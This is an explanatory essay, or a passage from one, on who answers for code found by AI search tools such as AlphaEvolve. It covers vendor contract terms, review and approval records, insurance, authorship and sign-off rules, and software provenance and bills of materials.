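| PacBio's error-correction model | Yes | Inside, whether or not a search improved it |

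Even if the routing rule is an AI system, most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include safety components of products and critical infrastructure, and tools for managing workers. A rule that only plans vehicle routes may fall outside these categories, but one that also assigns tasks to drivers is more likely to count as worker management.

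These duties also do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how companies can comply. If the routing rule injures someone before December 2027, the claimant cannot rely on a breach of the high-risk duties, even if a court later decides that the rule was AI.

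## Contracts and approvals: how responsibility moves to the user

A company that loses only money through a faulty algorithm usually has to rely on its contract with the supplier, which often settles in advance who bears the loss. The companies that sell AI coding tools write those contracts and leave most of the risk with the customer.

### Rights in the code and responsibility for its faults

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by subject, such as ownership or liability, and discussed the unclear ones until they agreed. They found that, throughout the documents, users receive rights in the code the tool produces and in return are responsible for making sure it is correct and legal. OpenAI, for example, assigns its rights in the output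 to the user, who "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness".

Other clauses settle who pays. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. JetBrains, itself an AlphaEvolve customer, requires users of its AI assistant to "indemnify, defend, and hold JetBrains harmless" against claims over what they put into the tool or get out of it. A liability cap limits how much the provider can owe. In Anthropic's consumer terms, the cap was $100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater. A user who had paid $240 and lost $50,000 through a faulty script could recover at most $240. OpenAI indemnifies its business customers, but they lose that protection if they ignored or switched off its safety features.

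Providers revise these terms often. Farrag and Saber collected a newer set in August 2026 and found that GitHub, Cursor, Anthropic and JetBrains, among others, still made users responsible for checking output. Cursor, which had updated its terms three days earlier, lets users turn on a feature that runs suggested code without review, but makes them "solely responsible" for the results, including outages and lost data.

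GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate output. Farrag and Saber found no such clause in the three volume-licensing documents they searched, though large customers may still have a duty to check under the general law. GitHub's terms also referred business users of its Copilot tool to a document that GitHub had withdrawn in March. Anyone investigating a failure first has to find out which version of the contract applied at the time.

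### The terms for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud's service terms of July 2026 have a clause on "Agentic AI Services" that makes the customer "solely responsible" for what such a service does, for deciding whether it suits the task and for supervising it in production. The clause applies to agentic features anywhere on Google's cloud platform, so it probably covers AlphaEvolve, which Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe as an agent. Google Cloud's log of contract changes shows that the company added terms for agentic services in April 2025, a month before it announced AlphaEvolve.

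Other clauses have much the same effect. The output of a generative AI service counts as the customer's own data, and customers are responsible for their data. Google also promises not to store the output outside the customer's account without permission. That protects trade secrets, but a customer that deletes its archive may destroy the only copy.

Google indemnifies customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. The indemnity doesn't cover failures of the code, and it applies only to unmodified output from certain services. Google Cloud (2026) listed the platform's general interface to Gemini models among those services in April, before AlphaEvolve's general release. It is unclear whether a discovered algorithm would qualify, because it starts from the customer's own seed program and an engineer may edit it before release.

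The customer may also have to defend Google against other people's claims over the customer's data and applications, according to ConductAtlas, a website that publishes machine-written summaries of contracts. In October 2026 Google extended this indemnity to breaches involving AI agents. If the worker hurt in the warehouse sued Google as a component manufacturer, Google could ask the warehouse company to pay, provided the summary is accurate, because the discovered routing rule counts as that company's data. The worker's claim would be unaffected, since EU law forbids contracts that limit liability to an injured person.

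Early customers had even less protection. AlphaEvolve's private preview, announced on 9 December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), lasted until the following July. Google supplies preview products "as is" and without any indemnity. It caps its liability at $25,000 or the agreement's general limit, whichever is lower, except for death or injury caused by negligence. A retailer that lost $2 million through faulty preview code could recover at most 1.25% of the loss.

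Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2026) also barred customers from using a preview product for production purposes without written permission. The ban may or may not cover running code that the product wrote. Google may well have given its early customers permission, since it advertised their results.

Even after the general release, a separate healthcare restriction bars customers from using Google's generative services for clinical purposes or for anything that needs a regulator's approval. A manufacturer that used AlphaEvolve to write software for a regulated medical device might therefore breach its contract even if the code worked perfectly.

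Treude argues that making users responsible suited tools that worked like a sophisticated autocomplete, but is less suitable for agents that plan and carry out large changes. The arrangement is easier to defend for a discovery run, because the customer writes the evaluator and chooses the winner, so it is usually in the best position to prevent a failure. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains describes the same division of work in Google's launch post, writing that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". The argument is weaker for anything that only Google controls, such as the default model, though a customer that tests the final code on fresh cases would catch many of the resulting faults.

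### A duty to check that leaves no record

If a contract makes the customer responsible for checking the code, one would expect some record of whether the customer checked it. Farrag and Saber looked for such a record in 121 archived web pages, 107 of them distinct. The pages included the documentation for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's controls on code changes, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

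A coding agent normally submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the main code. Farrag and Saber divided this process into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automatic checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. They examined five dimensions:

- authority: who may act;
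- execution: who acted, and under whose name;
- verification: who has to check, and whether the software enforces the check;
- consequence: whether the terms make the provider or the user responsible;
- record: what evidence remains afterwards.

An independent second coder classified the checking mechanisms without seeing the first coder's answers. The two agreed in 12 of 13 cases on whether a mechanism blocks progress until someone has done the check, and in 11 of 12 on whether a person does it. Some agreement would occur by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

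κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first question, observed agreement was 0.923 and chance agreement about 0.604, so κ is 0.81. For the second question, κ is 0.75. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These are good scores, but they are imprecise because there were so few cases. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.44 to 1. Both disagreements concerned the same rule, and the second coder had good reason to disagree, since he could not find the quoted rule in the archive because the page had failed to download.

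Several providers require users to verify output, but none of the documentation describes a record showing that a user did. GitHub's audit log shows that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented on it, and it keeps this entry for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that a company could not find out from the published record seven months later who endorsed a change. That seems too strong, because the pull request page normally still shows who approved it. But neither the page nor the log shows what the reviewer checked.

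The reliability of a claim that something does not exist depends on how thorough the search was. Farrag and Saber made eight narrower claims that a tool's documentation lacked something, and later readers refuted five of them. The main finding held up when a second coder checked it, but it covers only what the vendors document, and a company could keep its own record of its checks.

Software that requires a person to act before a change goes ahead cannot make them think about the change. By default, GitHub does not run automated workflows on a Copilot agent's pull request until someone with the right permissions clicks a button. The workflows then run whether or not that person has read the code. Of the 18 checking mechanisms that Farrag and Saber tabulated, 15 block progress until someone or something has done the check. Companies can leave 13 of those 15 switched off or let some people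 bypass them.

Data from pull requests are consistent with this picture. Farrag and Saber cite Peralta and colleagues, who read 717 pull requests by coding agents. Of the merged ones, 5.5% showed no visible interaction, and of the rejected ones, 33.1% gave no reason for the decision. Without comments, an investigator has no evidence of how the decision was made, though someone may still have read the code.

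### When a product gives the approval

Cursor sells a product that automatically approves pull requests. The customer sets the highest level of risk it may approve, and the product rates each change and approves those within that limit, unless an AI reviewer has found a problem that needs a person's attention. Cursor says this does not replace a full code review, and its terms still make the user responsible for evaluating every suggestion and for the risk of using it.

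These two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can delegate a task and remain responsible for it. But it can be hard to tell whether a person or the product approved something, because both leave the same kind of approval. GitHub's log has a field that marks AI agents, but a Cursor automation can run under the account of the employee who set it up. An investigator might then see an employee's name beside a decision the employee never made.

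Companies have long used bots that approve and merge routine updates once the tests pass, but those bots follow a fixed rule and do not assess the content of the change. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot's code reviewer could also approve changes if an administrator turns on the feature, which is off by default.

If a company used such a product at the end of a discovery run, one model would have written the code, a script would have selected it and another model would have approved it, so the approval would not be evidence that a person had reviewed the code. People would still have written the evaluator and set the risk limit, and an investigator would need to start with those decisions.

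### What the approval of a discovered algorithm proves

Discovered code is harder to review, even for a careful person. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes understanding the reasons for a change as the main challenge for reviewers, and a discovered algorithm may have no author to ask. An AI assistant may not help much, since the paper cites research in which reviewers with AI support found more minor problems but no additional serious ones.

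Suppose an engineer approved the warehouse routing rule and left no comments. The table shows what an investigator could learn from the approval alone.

| Question | What the approval shows |
|---|---|
| Who accepted the routing rule? | The account that approved it, though perhaps not whether a person was using it |
| Which code did they accept? | The version at that moment; depending on the settings, someone could have changed it before the merge |
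| How long did they spend on it? | At most the time between submission and approval |
| Did they read it? | Nothing |
| Did they compare the tests with the requirements? | Nothing |
| Did they know why the rule works? | Nothing, and possibly nobody knew |

The approval helps accountability by giving the investigator someone to question. But it is weak evidence that the person reviewed the code carefully, and it can suggest the opposite. If an engineer approved 300 lines of unfamiliar code after four minutes, a claimant's lawyer would cite the time as evidence of carelessness.

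The approval also doesn't show that the engineer should pay. The provider's contract is normally with the company, so its terms put the loss on the company, not on the engineer who gave the approval. The engineer may still get the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. The sign-off that some open-source projects require from contributors is a separate statement with its own rules.

Some of the most useful checks on a discovered algorithm leave a record. Running the winning algorithm on fresh cases produces a score, and an automatic check, such as one for the encryption routine's limit of 255, stays in the code. A reviewer can therefore show how they tested an algorithm even if they cannot explain why it works. It is fair to object that recording verification is pointless when the reviewer only reads the code, because reading leaves no natural trace and a compulsory form would show only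 that someone filled it in.

### Insurance for losses that stay with the deployer

A deployer that cannot pass a loss back to its supplier may hope that its insurer will pay. Until recently, general business policies mostly did not mention AI. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, made optional exclusions for generative AI available to American insurers. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that produce code. An insurer could therefore argue that an injury caused by the routing rule arose from generative AI, because a language model wrote the edits. The deployer would reply that the rule is an ordinary formula and that no AI was running at the time of the accident. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional errors.

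Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with an audit against its own standard. It is unclear whether policies written for AI models would cover ordinary code found by a search.

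Insurers of this kind want to see how well the system performs before they offer cover, and they typically also ask who oversees it and how the company monitors it. For a discovered algorithm, the score from the search would be a poor guide to performance. Luck tends to inflate the winning algorithm's score, so performance could appear to fall after release even if nothing had changed. An insurer that promised to pay for such a fall would want test results on fresh cases, and a deployer that never ran such a test would have little evidence to give.

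## Authorship and sign-off rules: who may put their name to the work

Contracts and insurance determine which company bears a loss, but not which person has to explain the code. Scientific journals and open-source projects have long asked people to sign their work and answer questions about it. In recent years, both have had to decide what signing means when a machine produced the work.

### Why journals do not accept a machine as an author

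Many medical journals follow the criteria in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. The ICMJE is the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Under its rules, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
- drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
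- final approval of the published version;
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

Accountability here means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of the work. Authors don't have to know every detail, but they should know which co-author is responsible for which part.

The argument against machine authors is that an author must be able to take responsibility for the work, and a chatbot cannot. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position in a 2023 statement. It added that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences.

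Accountability requires that someone can impose consequences, as well as that whoever is accountable can answer questions about the work. A good model can answer questions about a proof, perhaps better than the people who submitted it. But a reader commenting on *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in the mathematician Michael Harris's newsletter Silicon Reckoner, argues that holding software accountable is pointless because it makes no difference to the software. The claim that a machine cannot answer for its work therefore doesn't depend on how capable the machine is, and better models will not weaken it.

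The ICMJE holds humans responsible for everything they submit, including the parts a machine produced. They must disclose their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, help with writing belongs in the acknowledgements and help with data analysis in the methods section. The ICMJE added a separate section on AI in publishing to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026).

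### When the person who can answer did not have the idea

The ICMJE conditions require an author both to contribute to the work and to answer for it, but in discovery runs different people often do these two things. Suppose the warehouse company wrote a paper about its discovered routing rule. The engineer who designed the evaluator contributed to the design of the work and could easily qualify as an author. An engineer who only started the search with a one-line prompt might not. The head of operations approved the release and could have stopped it, but would meet the last two conditions at most. The ICMJE would put the head of operations in the acknowledgements, because general supervision alone does not make someone an author.

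Under these rules, colleagues may not exclude someone who meets the first condition from authorship by refusing them the chance to draft or approve the text. But nobody can become an author just by being willing to answer for the work. That is sensible for a system that also assigns credit, though it could leave a machine discovery with no author.

Scientific American describes two AI-assisted papers that reached a public archive on the same day. Ragavan wrote one by having the AI system work in two-hour stretches, checking its progress after each and redirecting it when needed. Ananth and Sahai wrote the other using a custom system in which AI models pursue and criticise possible solutions. They credit the model with the construction and the main ideas of the proof, but they refined and verified the work and take responsibility for its claims. Whether they pass the contribution test depends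 on how much weight verification gets, but they are clearly the right people to question about the proof.

One solution is to redefine "author". Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, describes the author as the person who can answer for a text, not its sole origin. That would clearly make Ananth and Sahai authors. But readers also use bylines to tell who did the work, and bylines are already unreliable for that. Camargo cites research by Draxler and colleagues in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still publicly declared themselves its authors.

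Another solution is to give a separate title to the people who answer for the work. In 1997 Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that papers list what each contributor did and name guarantors, who answer for the whole paper. The *BMJ*, another medical journal, asks for a guarantor who accepts full responsibility for the work, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. The ICMJE's current criteria do not include a guarantor. They include a corresponding author, but that person mainly handles communication with the journal.

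The guarantor seems a better model for discovered code than the author, because a guarantor does not need to have had the idea. The *BMJ* also requires guarantors to have access and control, which reduces the risk Elish describes, that blame falls on someone who had little influence over the result. A reviewer who has never seen the evaluator could not honestly sign as guarantor.

### The dispute of 2026

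In 2026 AI systems solved well-known open problems in mathematics, and people disagreed about whose name belonged on the results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) reserves both credit and responsibility for humans. It holds human authors alone responsible for the correctness of a result and for citing earlier work, whatever tools they used. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

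OpenAI separates credit from responsibility. In May 2026 it published a disproof of a famous conjecture in geometry, listing itself as the only author. Later that year it presented ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company wrote that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts, and OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness.

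OpenAI has a point about honesty, because people who sign for ideas they never had mislead readers and any employer who judges them by their papers. In reply, Silicon Reckoner cites the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science. The ACM does not allow collective authorship, and it requires every author to be an identifiable human being who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for all of the content. Harris, who helped to write the *Leiden Declaration*, concludes that OpenAI would have to name people to publish these results in an ACM journal. But those people would also need to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. If preparing the manuscript and choosing the problem did not qualify, the ACM could not publish the proof under anyone's name.

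Harris also quotes another of the declaration's authors, who called it "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. Readers of the post disagreed about how to assign credit and blame. One wanted a company praised for its software's good effects to be liable for the bad ones. Another would list the AI as a co-author, because the human authors already answer for everything in the paper.

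An earlier Silicon Reckoner post argues that decisions about who counts as an author are political and do not follow from the concept of an author. That seems right, and it makes the dispute easier to apply to software. An injured warehouse worker has little interest in who gets credit for the routing rule, so a company can set its sign-off policy solely to find someone who can explain the decision to use that rule.

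By that standard, a company's signature is not enough. OpenAI's announcement included a proof that non-sofic groups exist, a long-standing question in algebra. Scientific American reports that the initial press release seemed to overlook two recent papers that had brought the answer closer. The mathematician Fournier-Facio said that OpenAI's own mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas in the paper, and blamed the "big PR machine". A spokesperson then accepted responsibility on the company's behalf for the correctness of the results. The company's paper and press release thus gave different accounts of the earlier work, and no named author had to reconcile them. The ICMJE's rule for large groups would help, because it lets a group sign under a collective name but requires it to identify the members who take responsibility.

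Taking responsibility for correctness is also less risky in mathematics than in most software. OpenAI published its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, as the *Leiden Declaration* points out. But a warehouse rule usually has only test results and no proof, so whoever signs for it takes a much larger risk.

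Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, suggests that a model becomes a tool once its maker releases it. A researcher who uses it should disclose what the model did but need not list its maker as an author. On this view, Google is not an author of the algorithms that its customers find with AlphaEvolve, but it would still be the only party able to explain a fault that came from its default model.

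### A video as a test of understanding

A signature shows that someone is willing to answer for a work, but not that they are able to. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced a test of that ability for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and the organisers worry about speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers.

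STOC's call for papers requires all authors to be human and fully responsible for the contents. It also limits each author to five submissions and requires authors to disclose any substantive use of AI. Each submission needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work, and a paper without one counts as withdrawn. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the speaker must be visible and must not be AI-generated, although AI may help with the slides and the organisation of the talk. The video may not correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

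The organisers call these rules experiments and will not announce their decisions until February 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the videos reveal a lack of understanding. The workload is a problem because STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Their videos would total 555 to 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one person watched each video. A company that releases a few discovered algorithms a year could be much more thorough.

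An organisation deciding whether someone may sign off on an algorithm should probably ask them questions instead of requesting a video, because a speaker can rehearse a talk that an AI organised. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that mathematics departments rely more on discussion and oral examination when they hire people and train students.

For code, a colleague could ask the reviewer to predict what the algorithm will do in a case the reviewer has not prepared. For example, the cache rule from Dwivedula and colleagues gives an object 20 points for each past use and subtracts its age divided by 300. The colleague could ask how much older an object must be to lose the benefit of one use. A reviewer who understands the code can work out that the answer is 20 × 300 = 6,000 units of time. It would be unfair to fail a reviewer for not knowing why the divisor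 is 300. A better question is what happens on a system where most objects are reused only after 10,000 units. A reviewer who sees that the rule may discard them too early knows something about its limits, and the person who approves the release needs that information.

*Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives scientists the usual advice on AI-written code, which is to test it independently, read and understand it, and check that it matches how they expected to solve the problem. The first two apply fully to discovered code, but the third does not, because people often run a search hoping for a solution they would not have expected.

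### What a software sign-off certifies

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so many ask for a signed statement with each contribution. The best known is the Developer Certificate of Origin, which the Linux project introduced in 2004 after a company claimed that Linux contained its code. A contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the contribution, and that they created at least part of it, based it on work under a suitable licence, or received it unchanged from someone who certified the same. They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution.

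The certificate does not cover whether the code works, so an engineer can truthfully sign off a routine that fails on every second input. An investigator who finds a "Signed-off-by" line in a faulty program has found someone who vouched for the right to use the code, not for its safety.

The certificate also fits discovered code awkwardly. If a language model wrote every edit, the person who submits the result may not have created any of it. They could rely on the seed program's licence, but it may not cover what the search added.

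The table compares three projects that have responded in different ways. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system, Fedora is a complete system built around it, and QEMU is a program that imitates one type of computer on another.

| Project | AI-generated code | What the contributor vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed; an "Assisted-by" line should name the tool and the model version | The right to submit the code; the contributor must also review all of it and take full responsibility |
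| Fedora, policy of October 2025 | Allowed; contributors must disclose it if a significant part comes unchanged from a tool | Quality, licence compliance and usefulness; the contributor always counts as the author |
| QEMU, policy of June 2025 | Refused | The right to submit the code, which QEMU's maintainers thought nobody could safely certify for AI output |

The Linux kernel's rules forbid AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally make the certification. This is close to the ICMJE's reasoning about authors. Fedora's rule is closer to Bjerre's idea, because it treats the contributor as the author no matter who or what wrote the code. QEMU's ban on AI-generated code is mainly about copyright. It depends on whether a language model wrote the algorithm, regardless of whether the algorithm is safe, so it does little to settle who answers for failures.

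Another kernel signature, the "Reviewed-by" line, is more useful for that purpose. By adding it, reviewers certify that they carried out a technical review, raised any concerns with the contributor, were satisfied with the replies and know of no problem that should keep the code out. They expressly do not guarantee that the code will work properly in any given situation. A reviewer of discovered code could honestly make this modest promise, and it reveals more than the bare approvals that Farrag and Saber found in commercial tools.

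### What carries over to deployed code

A company could name a guarantor for each discovered algorithm before it goes into use, much as banks name an owner for each model. On the *BMJ*'s model, this person would need access to the evaluator and the archive, and the power to refuse release. Camargo lists duties a team should assign before a failure: who can stop a release, who must question the evidence for accepting the code, and who investigates, repairs and explains. The guarantor need not do all of this alone, but should know who does each part. Someone else has to take over the role when the guarantor leaves, because the code may run for years afterwards.

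The practice of disclosing AI use in research papers also carries over to deployed algorithms. If a note records that a search found the code, and names the search system and model version, later engineers will know not to look for a designer's reasons behind an odd constant. A signed build record can tie the note to a particular file. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed statements, and he lists each task for which he used a model in the essay. Voluntary disclosure depends on goodwill. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening every new paper in two fields of mathematics for five days in September 2026 to check for a statement on AI. He also wanted to write to some authors about their duty to report their methods. A company can enforce disclosure more easily by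 blocking any release that lacks the note.

When a journal retracts a paper that turns out to be wrong, readers know not to rely on it, but withdrawing a deployed algorithm does not undo the harm it has already done. Withdrawing the routing rule would protect other workers, but it would not heal the one who was hurt. If a faulty algorithm in a sequencing instrument had produced wrong results, someone would have to find the patients and repeat their tests. Unlike an author, a guarantor for deployed code should therefore confirm before release that the company can restore the old version quickly and knows where the new one runs and whom it could affect. The company would still pay for any harm, since few employees would agree to be guarantors if the title made them personally liable.

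## Software provenance: what the records prove about origin

Someone who signs for an algorithm before release can answer for it later only if the code that ran is the code they approved. Software companies have tools for showing this, because attackers have repeatedly inserted malicious code into programs between the programmer and the customer. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, attackers broke into the company's build system and added their own code each time the system assembled the product, so reviewing the source code would not have revealed it.

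These tools produce provenance, which is verifiable information about where a piece of software came from and how it was made. Provenance is usually an attestation, a signed, machine-readable statement about how someone produced or checked the software.

### From commit to deployment

Suppose the warehouse company releases its discovered routing rule with signed provenance. The release has these steps:

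1. An engineer commits the rule, which means saving it as a new version in the company's code repository. The commit gets an identifier calculated from its contents.
2. A build service fetches that commit and turns the source code into a program that the warehouse computers can run.
3. The service calculates the program's hash, a short fingerprint of the file.
4. The service writes an attestation that links the hash to the commit, and signs it.
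5. Before installing the program, the deployment software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and confirms that the build service and the repository are the ones the company expects. If anything differs, it refuses to install the program.

The hash usually comes from SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) attempts to find another program with the same hash by trial and error, so a matching hash is practically proof that the file is the same.

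Three projects supply most of the parts of a provenance record. The first, in-toto, defines a format for attestations. As Xygeni's *Attestation format* explains, a signed envelope contains a statement, which identifies the files it applies to (the subject) and makes claims about them (the predicate). Sigstore provides signatures, ties each one to a logged-in account or an automated job, and records it in a public log, so nobody has to guard a secret key for years. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies which claims a provenance statement should contain.

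SLSA's *Build* track also has four levels, which indicate how far others can trust the record.

| Level | Requirement | How hard it is to fake the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no record |
| 1 | A record shows how the company built the program | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| 3 | The service also keeps builds apart and keeps its signing key away from the customer's build steps | Too hard for most attackers |

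These levels all concern mistakes and tampering during the build and release. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality, so a badly designed routing rule gets Level 3 provenance if the company builds it on a Level 3 service.

SLSA's case studies include Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks software before it runs in the company's data centres. Because AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is part of Borg, it may well have passed this check. If so, Google could prove which version of the rule it was running on a given day, but not that the rule was good.

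### An attestation for the routing rule

The attestation for the warehouse's program might look like this, with the identifiers shortened and the optional fields mostly left out:

```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "routing-rule", "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "warehouse-release",
      "externalParameters": {
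        "repository": "warehouse/routing", "ref": "main"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "warehouse/routing",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "4be1..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "company-build-service" },
      "metadata": { "startedOn": "2026-11-03T09:14:00Z" }
    }
  }
}
```

The fields have these meanings:

- `subject` identifies the finished program by its name and hash.
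- `buildType` names the standard procedure that the build service followed.
- `externalParameters` contains the company's instructions to the service, in this case to build the main version of the routing code. The deployment software has to check these, because anyone who can start a build can set them.
- `resolvedDependencies` lists what the service fetched, including the exact commit. SLSA asks only for a best effort at completeness here.
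- `builder` names the service that vouches for the rest. The deployment software should accept a signature only from whoever is entitled to sign for that service. GitHub can sign for its own build service, for example, but not for Google's.
- `startedOn` is the time when the build began.

After an accident, an investigator could use this record to show that the program in the warehouse came from commit 4be1 and that nobody had altered it since the build. That would rule out tampering and the accidental release of a different version. But the record would not show whether a person designed the rule, because every field would be the same if an engineer had written it by hand.

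### The record starts after the search has ended

This record begins with the commit, which is made after the discovery run is over, and it doesn't include the seed program, the evaluator or the rejected candidates. The repository will normally show the engineer who made the commit as the author, even though she neither wrote the code nor thought of the idea.

A company could fit some of the missing information into the existing format. SLSA has an optional field for byproducts, extra files that might help after an incident, but advises against storing every intermediate file there. The company could store a hash of the archive there instead of its 6,000 programs. If the archive later became evidence in court, anyone could use the hash to check that nobody had edited it since the release. The hash would be useless if the company had let the archive expire.

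SLSA allows companies to add their own fields, such as a label saying that a search found the code. Software that does not recognise an added field has to ignore it, so the label would have no effect on other companies' checks. SLSA also recommends that deleting an added field should never turn a refusal into an approval. A company that ran extra tests only on labelled code would go against this recommendation, because an engineer could avoid the tests by leaving out the label. A safer rule would require every release to state whether its working idea came from a person or a search, and would block any release that doesn't. Someone could still give a false answer, but it would be in a signed record.

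Edits by hand also break the link between released code and the search that produced it. In Gorantala and colleagues' encryption run, a programmer merged the best program into an existing library. Even one extra space changes a file's hash, so the hash of released code may not match any candidate in the archive. A programmer can preserve the link by committing the winning program exactly as the search produced it, then making any changes in a second commit. The repository will then show which lines came from the search and which from the programmer.

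The records also show little about what people did. Farrag and Saber point out that in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore establish that a step ran and that a named identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change. This is true of build records but seems too broad for the current version of SLSA as a whole, because the highest level of its *Source* track requires two trusted persons to review every change to protected versions of the code. That requirement is mainly meant to stop one person from slipping in something malicious, and two honest reviewers could still approve a routing rule that neither understood.

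One of SLSA's guiding principles is to "trust code, not individuals", because code can be analysed, while people make mistakes and lose control of their passwords. This principle is sensible for security, but accountability needs a person who can explain why the company accepted the code.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. Its main use is to find out quickly who is affected when a component is faulty. If AlphaDev's sorting routines had a bug, a company could search its bills of materials for the C++ library that contains them.

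In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, an updated list of what an SBOM should contain. The list has 17 data fields, including each component's name, version, licence, hash and producer, but none covers how the code was designed. The "SBOM Tool Name" field is for the tool that generated the SBOM, not for a tool such as AlphaEvolve that designed the code.

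Discovered code can also be hard to find in such a list. CISA treats a company's own code as a component if it is an independent, trackable unit. Google's seven-line Borg rule would hardly qualify, so the list would show only the scheduler that contains it. A larger algorithm might get its own entry, but CISA asks for only one organisation to be named as the producer. For the routing rule, that would presumably be the warehouse company and not Google, even though Google's model wrote the edits.

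The two widely used formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have extensions for AI. SPDX has separate profiles for AI models and datasets. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal on GitHub for checking these lists, shows that CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models and a "model card" for details such as training methods. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its own voluntary list for AI systems, covering areas including models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Allan Friedman, who used to lead CISA's work on bills of materials, liked much of it but called many of the categories "hard to measure", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

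These extensions describe AI inside a product, not AI that helped to make it. PacBio's error-correction model would need an entry, while the Borg rule would not, because it contains no model. An AI bill of materials could describe Klarna's neural network in detail and might list the training software as a dependency, but it would have no dedicated place to record that a search had rewritten that software.

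A company can still record that a search found its code. Under the G7 list, a bill can state that one component is largely derived from another, so the company could name the seed program as the ancestor. In CycloneDX, it could add a custom property or describe the search run in an optional section on how a component was made. But there seems to be no standard field for this information, so another company's software would have no fixed place to check for it.

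### European rules on documentation and reporting

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require bills of materials for most software and connected devices sold in the EU from 11 December 2027, when most of its duties take effect. Products already on the market by then are exempt from these duties unless they are substantially modified after that date.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and they cover older products too. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. The deadlines are:

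- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem;
- a full notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, adds that these duties continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but that manufacturers need not search old products for problems. Manufacturers would not normally have to report an injury in a crowded aisle under this law, because a poor routing decision is not a security incident.

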